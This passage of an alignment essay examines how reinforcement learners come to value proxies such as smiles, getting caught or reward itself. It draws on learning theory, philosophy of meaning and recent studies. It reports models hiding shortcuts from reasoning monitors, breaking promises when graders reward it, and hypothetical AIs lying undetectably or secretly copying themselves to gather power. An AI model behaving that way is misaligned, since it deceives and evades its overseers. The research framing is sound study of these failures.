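Soares and Turner disagree most deeply about what happens when the AI reflects on its own values. Soares observes that a person may strongly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling a faint unease about it, and that the enjoyment, though stronger, might not survive reflection. Turner replies that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would reject any change it expected to lead to fewer of them. This seems right if diamonds are what motivates the AI while it is deciding. But another commenter suggests that the values most closely tied to planning, such as seeking power or doing science,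 would have an advantage, and that the AI might come to see its other values the way people see an urge to eat ice cream, which few regard as a moral principle.

The commenters also argued about whether human evolution supports Soares. One asked whether people will stop having children as they become smarter, since evolution gave them separate drives rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that some satisfy those drives with contraception and pets. Most people in rich countries still have children, as the first commenter insisted, so the drives have not failed completely. But this evidence compares people who differ in wealth and education, and a machine that reflected on its values and rewrote them would change far more than that.

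### Would teaching happiness first block "smile"?

Turner's curriculum teaches the intended concept first so that it will prevent rival concepts from gaining value later. To do this for happiness, trainers might have the learner listen to people on the telephone, where it cannot see smiles, and reward it when the people are happy. Someone would have to judge the voices, since the smile detector would not work. If "happiness" reaches a value of 1 before the trainers switch to the smile detector, "smile" gains no value as long as everyone who smiles is happy, because the error is 0.

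A single rewarded posed smile starts to undo this. The learner predicts 0 and receives 1, so the value of "smile" rises to 0.4. It then predicts too much reward for the next genuine smiles, and the corrections bring "smile" to 0.08 and "happiness" to 0.92. Each further posed smile reduces the remaining value of "happiness" by another 8 percent, leaving it at 0.43 after ten. If the detector keeps rewarding smiles without happiness, the early lesson only delays the learner from coming to value the proxy.

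One commenter on Turner's post argues that each update changes a very large network only slightly, so such networks may depend less on the order of training and may strengthen every concept that fits the rewards. The commenter also doubts that training would depart from ideal reasoning in just the ways a designer needs. Brown and Young's maze agents showed blocking, but the order of training explained little of the variation in their choices.

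An early value would last longer if the learner stopped updating it. Byrnes counts Turner's story among the cases in which the AI itself causes this. People similarly avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted, and Byrnes calls this kind of avoidance deliberate incomplete exploration. A machine that valued happiness might stay away from shops full of posed smiles so that it never learned to like them. But a machine that valued smiles could also avoid the experiences that would have corrected it.

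Designers who stop the updates themselves run a similar risk, because the value function then keeps whatever it learned by accident early in training. Byrnes has no neat solution and suspects that halting all updates after a set time would be too crude.

Byrnes's earlier plan to set the value of "human flourishing" by hand skips the curriculum, but the designer still has to find the right concept. One way, described in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), would be to play videos and note which neurons are active when somebody says the words. But those neurons might represent "a person saying 'human flourishing'" or "a person in a video saying it", so Byrnes suggests studying when else they are active and what they connect to. This also decorrelates the concept from its proxies, and because the test cases don't have to trigger a reward, a crude detector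 can't affect them. People still have to judge which cases involve flourishing.

### Giving the behavior another explanation

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues describe a way to separate two habits in a language model's training without adding new examples. In one experiment, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters, so the data didn't separate the two habits. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompts that said the model always speaks in Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English but kept the capital letters.

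Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This closely resembles Kamin's conclusion about his rats, with the instruction playing the role of the noise that already predicted the shock. It also fits Azarbal and colleagues' finding that models cheated more when the instruction to cheat was missing from the training prompts than when it stayed in.

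The method can limit the damage from a flawed reward. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

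For the learner with a smile detector, the equivalent would be to tell it that today's exercise is about getting smiles, whether or not people are happy. The concept "today's exercise" could then receive some of the credit that would otherwise go to "smile". But the designer has to know about the flaw to write the instruction, so this can't deal with proxies that nobody has thought of. The learner may also learn to pursue smiles whenever a situation resembles the exercise. And a brain-like machine might not respond to instructions the way a language model does.

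Another option is to train on situations quite unlike the ones of concern. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), testing whether the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on this test but not on separate audits. When they instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

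Decorrelation is one possible explanation. In the training cases that resembled the test, good behavior always occurred with the features of that kind of scenario, so a model could learn to limit good behavior to scenarios where it recognized them. A model giving advice does not face the temptation itself, so the advice cases shared fewer surface features with the test, and whatever carried over from them is more likely to have been general. It could have been a concern for acting well, but "say what a thoughtful adviser would say" would also fit the training and lower the misbehavior score. More varied training could separate some of these possibilities, but it can't separate good behavior from anything that accompanies every reward, and it may favor reward-seeking.

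## Concepts that fit every reward: being rewarded and not being caught

To separate a concept from a proxy, trainers need situations in which one is present without the other. They can't create such situations for the concept "I am getting a reward", because the learner is getting a reward exactly when the reward function fires. Replacing diamonds with sapphires or using a perfect smile detector doesn't change this. Byrnes points out in *The technical alignment problem* that a value function that simply values reward is consistent with any history of rewards.

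The concept "getting caught lying" is almost as hard to deal with, because trainers who want an honest machine can penalize only the lies they detect. Every penalty for lying is therefore also a penalty for getting caught.

### Lying and getting caught

Suppose a machine tells 100 lies. Its trainers detect 30 of them and give a reward of −1 for each, while the other 70 get a reward of 0. The only pair of values that fits all 100 cases is 0 for "lying" and −1 for "getting caught". If the undetected lies earn a reward because they please people, "lying" gets a positive value.

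Better detection makes undetected lies rarer, but as long as any remain, the concept of being caught fits the penalties better than the concept of lying. To teach an aversion to lying itself, the trainers would have to penalize lies they don't know about. They can set traps, in which the machine expects to get away with a lie and doesn't. But the machine might learn only that people check more often than it had thought.

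A machine has to decide whether to lie before it knows whether anyone will notice. If it can't tell which lies people will detect, it gives all lies their average value, −0.3 in this example, and so has some reason to be honest. Once it learns which statements people can check, it can predict penalties better by giving lies people can check a value of −1 and all other lies a value of 0. Its better understanding of people would then remove its reluctance to tell undetectable lies.

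In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes is fairly sure that a learner would acquire the wrong concept first, "don't get caught being misleading" rather than "don't be misleading", because getting caught is directly connected to something the other person does, such as getting annoyed. He doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler, since both concepts require a model of what the other person believes.

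Cue competition would then favor the concept of getting caught. Suppose "getting caught" has a salience of 0.4, "misleading someone" has 0.1, and people detect all of the machine's clumsy early lies. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the values settle at −0.8 and −0.2, respectively. When the machine later gets away with a lie, the predicted value is −0.2 but the reward is 0, so the value of "misleading someone" rises to −0.18. After ten such lies, it is about −0.07. These saliences are invented, and Byrnes supports his claim about the order of learning with an argument rather than an experiment.

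Byrnes expects the result to be dangerous. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible behavior and the state of the world. An AI trained this way might start by breaking rules in small, deniable ways. When this is rewarded, it learns that breaking rules without getting caught is generally good, and it might eventually try to copy itself onto the internet in secret and gather power there. Byrnes thinks the argument also applies to future language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

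People seem to be a counterexample, since many stay honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he says he would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant to him. On his account, the brain's reward function responds partly to what a person is thinking, so it can penalize someone even if nobody else finds out what they did.

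A designer could try to copy this by making rewards depend on a machine's thoughts. Language models write out some of theirs, but penalizing what they write can backfire. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

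The model may not have intended to hide anything. Training penalized written mentions of shortcuts, which made them rarer. Byrnes considers it more promising to use tools that read a network's internal activity instead of its words, though he expects many such plans to fail. Such a tool is still a detector, so the concept "not getting caught thinking about it" would also fit every penalty it triggers.

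### Would a learner come to want reward?

A concept can fit every reward without gaining much value. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner may end up with only a weak desire for reward. The thought of reward often comes after the reward, too late to get credit for it. The learner's built-in priors may also favor other explanations, such as the cake. Finally, a concept like "my reward signal" takes some self-understanding to form, and by then "cake", "friends" and many other concepts may already predict the rewards well enough to block it from gaining value.

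People fit this description fairly well. Most of us like to feel good, but we don't put pleasure above everything else. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that many people avoid highly addictive drugs even though their reward function would rate the drugs highly. Some go further and change the reward function itself, as an alcoholic may do by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We approve of this because we share the person's goals. A programmer whose machine edited its own reward function to protect its current goals would have more reason to worry.

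In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner makes a more general argument against expecting AI systems to want reward. When an AI is rewarded for putting away trash, for example, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a later description of one such computation, a rule that makes the AI grab trash when its trash detector activates near the center of its view. Reward isn't part of this rule. If the AI wasn't thinking about reward when it acted, the reward couldn't strengthen any thought about reward.

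Turner limits this argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a learned model to plan. For these methods, he denies that reward will in general become the AI's goal, but he does not rule out that it could.

One reply is that some systems fall outside these limits. A planner such as MuZero predicts the reward from each plan and searches for the plan with the highest prediction, so it optimizes reward to the extent that its predictions are accurate. Brain-like AGI would have a value function that evaluates plans in a similar way. Another reply is that even if Turner is right about what reward does, a model may sometimes think about how its work will be graded. If this helps it score well, training should strengthen the habit just as it strengthens recognizing trash.

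### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model knows what its grader rewards, training can't reveal whether the model cares about the grader's judgment or about the task. But researchers can give a model false beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to test versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

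They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and style guides and trained the model on them. In one set of documents, the automatic grader preferred one way of writing a Python list and users preferred another. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

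Here f is a feature, such as the compact style of writing lists, and each rate is how often a copy's code has that feature. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap. The documents had to describe the grader and the users as having conflicting preferences, because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also repeated the test, replacing the users first with OpenAI's leadership and then with an invented European law.

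The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers four stages of the run and 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training against all three rivals. The gap changed little when the documents compared two of the rivals with each other instead, so the model had not simply become more responsive to statements about anyone's preferences. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some of the others.

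Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
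|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be quite honest, but mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

In another case, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". The researchers chose this example because it is striking, so it shows that such behavior occurs but not how common it is.

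The method was checked on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average gap on the list-writing feature rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating behavior less strongly.

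These results make it hard to argue that reward plays no part in what trained models pursue, but they don't show what o3 ultimately wanted. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The first would be a credit error, in which the learner comes to value reward itself. In the second case, the model might value reward only because it is useful. The experiment also measured behavior rather than the values in a value function, and all the o3 results come from a single training run.

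*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) was a first attempt to find the effect in another model. It tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been gentler or different in kind, or the method may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

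### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

The usual way to stop a model from pursuing a proxy is to train it in more varied situations. With reward-seeking, this could have the opposite effect, and researchers have begun to use ideas from evolutionary biology to work out why.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread during reinforcement learning although the reward doesn't target it. They arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, it is:

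Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt at a task has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and z̄ is the share of attempts that have it. Training multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor proportional to w, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if attempts with the trait tend to do better than the others.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts, and that these succeed 80 percent of the time and the rest 40 percent. If training strengthens attempts in proportion to their success, the average success rate w̄ is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.08 − 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.036. The share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader therefore rises by 0.036/0.44, or about 8 percentage points, in one round. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their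 version of the equation closely tracked the traits of language models during real training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A model that has to learn a hundred other games gets less practice at a trick that works in only one, but every game gives it practice at working out what gets rewarded.

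*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Even if the AI being trained hardly ever thinks about reward at first, sufficiently varied training can make such thinking dominant. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed is roughly a straight-line function of the starting probability of such thinking, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time.

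A value function that learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule would show the same tendency. Suppose there are n kinds of task, each with its own cue of salience 0.4, and that the concept "this will earn a reward" has a salience of 0.1 and is active before every reward of 1. All values start at 0, the tasks come in mixed order, and the learner changes its values in small steps. Each task's cue gains credit only from its own task, but the shared concept gains credit from all n of them. It ends up with a value of:

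0.1n / (0.4 + 0.1n) = n / (n + 4)

With one kind of task, the wish for reward has a value of 0.2 and the task's own cue has 0.8. With four kinds, the split is even, and with 36, the wish for reward has 0.9.

This calculation assumes that the learner already has the concept of reward when training starts. In Byrnes's brain-like learner, the concept would form late, after other concepts had already received most of the credit. But language models are trained on text about graders, tests and rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so blocking may protect them less.

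The calculation also applies to any other concept that is active before every reward. "Doing what the user wants" would benefit from variety just as much if the grader always rewarded it. Variety therefore strengthens general motives over narrow ones, but it doesn't determine which general motive the model learns. Flawed graders favor reward-seeking, because a model that follows the user's wishes loses reward whenever the grader's scores conflict with those wishes. If the grader makes no mistakes, the outcome depends more on the model's initial state. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses another simplified model to illustrate how the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns, since early success leads to more practice.

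Reward may also be too narrow a description of what such a model would want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously. For instance, a model might care about whether training preserves its behavior. It would then behave well in training for a different reason than a reward-seeker, and it would pose different risks.

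Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets as much reward as a model that cares about the task, so training does not favor the other model. If it predicts wrongly and gets a penalty, it may correct its predictions about the grader and keep seeking reward.

### Too much updating and too little

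In Byrnes's distinction between inner and outer misalignment, a value function is inner misaligned when it predicts reward wrongly. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to a plan to break into the reward circuit and set the signal to its maximum, so one that gave the plan a low value would count as inner misaligned. Byrnes concludes that accurate prediction isn't always desirable. An update that makes such a plan more attractive is bad even though it makes the value function more accurate.

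*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the general dilemma, of which this is an extreme case. Continued updating teaches a value function the errors in its reward function, while stopping the updates preserves whatever it learned by accident. The paper compares the updating to a river that "wants to flow into the sea", because it keeps finding ways around any barrier. On this account, specification gaming results from updates that make the machine's motives worse, and goal misgeneralization from a lack of updates that would have corrected them.

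With unlimited updating, people can at least study the reward function and try to predict how a machine might exploit it. If updating stops early, the machine's values depend on which concepts it learned first. That order depends on its inductive biases, its training environment and perhaps the random seed. Byrnes considers this unpredictability a minor problem compared with what may happen to a fixed value when the machine's concepts change.

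The dilemma looks like overfitting, in which a network first learns the broad pattern in its data and then starts to memorize accidental details. Engineers prevent this with regularization, such as stopping training early, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), or pushing all the weights towards zero (weight decay). If the intended concept were the broad pattern and the flaws in the reward were the accidental details, the same methods would keep the concept and discard the flaws.

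Stopping early can't favor the intended concept if the unintended one is just as simple or easier to learn. In the example of the misleading machine, aversion to getting caught grew four times as fast as aversion to misleading people from the first update. Stopping early would preserve that ratio, and stopping later would leave even less aversion to misleading people.

Weight decay doesn't help either. It favors the smallest weights that still predict the penalties, and a more active concept can produce the same value with a smaller weight. If every lie leads to a penalty, very slight weight decay again gives −0.8 for "getting caught" and −0.2 for "misleading someone". Stronger decay shrinks both values toward zero but keeps their ratio.

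Developers of language models use another kind of regularization, a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behavior. Byrnes considers this a separate matter, because the penalty restricts what a system does, while his dilemma concerns what the system wants. He has long wanted to visit Paris, for example, but has never gone. He also expects useful AGI to need plans unlike anything in its training, which the penalty would discourage.

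He thinks it is more promising to block only certain updates, as he believes the brain does when it learns about other people only in their presence. A designer could similarly let the value of "misleading someone" change only when people can check what the machine has told them. Lies it got away with at other times would then no longer weaken its aversion to misleading people. But "getting caught" would still have four times the value of "misleading someone", because the difference came from lies that people did detect.

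## Whether a history of rewards settles what is valued

The examples so far have given the learner's concepts English names, such as "smile" and "getting caught". A real learner has only unlabelled variables, and somebody has to work out what each one stands for. In Yudkowsky's story about the tanks, nobody could tell from the photographs what the network would learn. Here we can suppose that training is over and we have a complete record of it. Some philosophers have argued that even a complete record can fit several meanings equally well, with no further fact that determines which is correct. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a learner values smiles or happiness.

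### Rabbits, emeralds and sums

In *Word and Object* (1960), Willard Van Orman Quine imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker could also mean attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which expression means "the same", and a different decision would support a different translation. A learner rewarded for happy people could similarly come to value either "happy person" or "happy moment in a person's life". The two are present on the same occasions but can lead to different plans. A machine that counted happy people might prefer two people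 who were happy for a minute each to one who was happy for a lifetime, while a machine that counted happy moments would prefer the lifetime.

Nelson Goodman described an invented color, "grue", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support predicting both that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and that they will be blue. A similar concept for a machine to learn might be "happy while people can still correct the machine, and smiling afterwards", which fits every reward for a happy, smiling person that the machine could receive in training.

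Saul Kripke applied the doubt to what a person meant by a word in the past in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and now work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should answer 5 to use the word as you did before. All your past answers fit both functions. You could reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, but Kripke points out that people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and we don't conclude that they mean some odd function that makes those answers correct.

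Quine's linguist could only watch and ask questions, but a contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* suggests looking inside the mind. We don't see a penny as two halves joined together, and if the visual system has a separate mechanism for tracking objects, scientists might be able to check whether it is tracking one thing or two. Similarly, if a learner's world-model keeps the same variable for a person from day to day, that would be evidence that it represents people rather than moments.

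### Flies, food and small dark moving things

A frog will snap at a passing fly, and also at a small pellet that someone rolls past. Cells in its visual system respond to both. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the activity of these cells means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

The possibility of error matters because many philosophers think that a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees windblown paper out of the corner of an eye and takes it for a cat. The paper triggered the thought, but the thought was about a cat. A theory of content has to separate what a state means from everything that can trigger it, and statistics alone can't do this. A red face can be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, as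 the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out. A smile can also be a sign of happiness, politeness or nerves.

Teleological theories rely on a thing's function, which is what evolution or a similar process selected it to do. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't do so. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating food and sometimes fail to indicate it.

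Fred Dretske held that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, and that conditioning can give it that function. His argument implies that the frog's state has no determinate meaning, because there is only one fixed route from the object to the snap. An animal that keeps learning new signs of the same thing can have a state with a determinate meaning, because the signs change while the thing they indicate stays the same. A learner rewarded for smiles might learn to predict a smile from a laugh or a relaxed voice. It learns each sign because the sign predicts reward, and the reward fires on smiles, so on Dretske's theory the learner's state probably means "smile".

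Ruth Millikan worked out what a state means by looking at the part of the system that uses it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call means whatever circumstance would make the listeners' response appropriate for survival. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive when it brought them food, so the frog's state means "food" and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. In the smile-rewarded learner, the planner uses the state, and acting on it succeeded when it produced a smile and therefore a reward, which again suggests that the state means "smile". However, engineers also select among machines. If they keep the ones that make people happy and scrap the rest, the state could instead mean "happy person" on Millikan's theory, depending on which selection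 process we count.

Karen Neander argued that what a sensory state represents depends on what the sensory system has the function of responding to. The frog's cells respond to food by detecting its size, darkness and movement, so on her view they represent those features, and the frog is not mistaken about a pellet that has them. Her theory might imply that the learner values something even cruder than "smile", such as a certain curve of the mouth.

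Jerry Fodor doubted that selection could settle the question. If nearly every small dark moving thing near the frog's ancestors was a fly, we can say equally well that evolution selected a mechanism for snapping at flies or one for snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor proposed that a state means X if other things trigger it only because X does, and not the other way round. Flies trigger the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving, so he too took the state to mean "small dark moving thing". On this theory, if a learner recognizes happy people only by their smiles, its state means "smile". If it can also recognize happiness in a letter, and smiles trigger the state only because the learner takes them as signs of happiness, the state means "happiness".

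Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the many replies to Fodor's objection is convincing.

The smile-rewarded learner is an easier case than the frog in one respect. Pellets don't feed frogs, so what the frog's cells detect differs from what kept its ancestors alive. A posed smile does trigger the learner's reward, so the learner is more like a frog that could live on pellets. The CoinRun agents were closer to the real frog, because their reward came from the coin while their critic responded to the end wall. On Millikan's theory, the critic's high estimate beside the wall could mean "coin", and the agent would be mistaken each time it ran past a coin to reach the wall, but that wouldn't help anyone who wanted it to get the coin.

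Theories based on history have another odd consequence, which is that two physically identical creatures can have thoughts about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that supporters of these theories usually accept this. If two training runs, one with a smile detector and one with a perfect happiness detector, happened to end with identical weights, the two machines might value different things according to these theories. They would still make the same choices in the same situations as long as neither learned any more, so a designer who wants to predict those choices needs to know the weights.

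### More natural meanings, and desire as a link to reward

David Lewis offered a different answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Having a particular electric charge is a highly natural property, being green is much less natural, and being grue is less natural still. If two interpretations fit someone's behavior equally well, the one that uses more natural properties is the better candidate for what the person means. Lewis used this to explain why we mean "plus" rather than "quus".

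Lewis's principle would exclude "happy while people can still correct the machine, and smiling afterwards". It helps much less in choosing between "smile" and "happiness", since a smile is also a reasonably natural thing, and perhaps a simpler one. Lewis was also describing what makes an interpretation correct, and an interpretation does not change a machine's choices. Whether learners prefer natural concepts depends on how training works.

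Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that drives the brain's reward system and so makes it a reward. Pleasure and motivation are normal effects of a desire, but the desire itself is the link to reward. On this view, if we count the smile detector as part of the machine, the machine wants smiles as soon as someone connects the detector, before training has changed the value function. If training later credited the wrong concept, the machine would still want smiles but would pursue something else.

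Byrnes would look for the desire in the value function instead. What we are trying to predict matters more than which of them is right about the word "desire". The value function better predicts the machine's next plan. If the machine keeps learning for years, its plans will increasingly reflect the reward function, and Schroeder's description becomes more useful.

### Working backwards from behavior to reward

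Engineers face a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behavior and infers the reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the observations don't require it.

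Some of the ambiguity is harmless. We can change any reward function R₁ into another by potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. Suppose Φ is 1 when someone is smiling and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The machine gets an extra 0.9 when a smile begins, −0.1 for each step that it lasts, and −1 when it ends. After discounting, these extra amounts cancel out, so the same plans are best under both functions, even though R₂ looks like a reward for starting smiles.

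*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what various kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. For example, people who compare two clips of behavior reveal more about their preferences if they make mistakes in a certain regular way, because the frequency of mistakes then shows how close the two clips are in value. Perfect comparisons show only which clip is better.

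Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want the best behavior in the same environment, but it can do harm in a new one. Suppose that in training, a joke makes a person happy half the time. One reward function gives 1 if the person becomes happy and 0 otherwise. Another gives −9 if the person becomes happy and 10 otherwise. The average reward for telling the joke is 0.5 under both, so the observed choices can be the same. If the joke always works in the new environment, the reward for telling it is 1 under the first function and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a wide class of data, the inferred reward can be essentially anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. This result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, not only on the action itself.

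A learner that receives the rewards directly has better evidence than someone who only watches behavior, because it receives the actual reward for a happy person, whether that is 1 or −9. But Skalse and colleagues also consider a learner that is given the exact total reward of every possible course of events, and even that learner can't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in its environment. As long as Yudkowsky's machine is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, no record of its rewards can show how much reward those faces would bring.

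More varied evidence helps observers identify an agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observers can recover the reward of a kind of agent that acts somewhat randomly if they see the same agent act with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

These results assume that we know how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption because people are irrational in systematic ways. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior π:

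p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's policy π perfectly still has to infer both its planner p and its reward function R. Any reward function will fit, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples. The agent might want nothing and act as it does anyway. It might want to do exactly what it does at each moment and be perfectly rational. Or it might want the opposite of what it does and be perfectly irrational. In that case, a person who spends years helping others would want to harm them and fail every time.

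Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these three explanations, which we would normally reject as contrived, are among the simplest available, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each pair. A reasonable account of a person's biases and goals takes a longer program, and reversing both the goals and the planner makes that program only slightly longer. The measure depends on the programming language, so the argument needs a language without special shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share such assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

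This argument is much weaker for a machine we have built. The designer of a brain-like learner wrote the part that turns values into plans and knows that this part keeps high-value thoughts. A planner that did the reverse would be visible in the code.

### Wanting vegetables or wanting health

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of her AI assistant. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a common failure in systems that learn a reward function from people's choices.

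Systems that learn a reward function from human preferences usually assume that when a person prefers one clip of behavior to another, the preferred clip contains more reward. But people also care about where a clip ends. Someone comparing two moves in a game will probably choose the one that leaves the player better placed, even if neither scores a point. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, the system learns their value function and treats it as the reward function, so it rewards the machine for being in a promising position.

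They use an example with three states to show how much damage this can do. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, which we can set at 20. The state just before it brings −1 per step. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a waiting state that brings no reward, and we can suppose that it takes 100 steps on average to leave. The whole loop takes 102 steps and brings 19, about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives 1 instead of −1 for the state before the goal. The loop then seems to bring 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while stopping just before the goal seems to bring 1 per step. The agent stops there and actually receives −1 per step, the worst possible result.

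The example is artificial, but agents have done something similar. In the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to get past a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

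Designers can make this mistake themselves when they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping is safer because it removes the bonus when the agent leaves the rewarded state and gives none for staying there.

### What the weights settle

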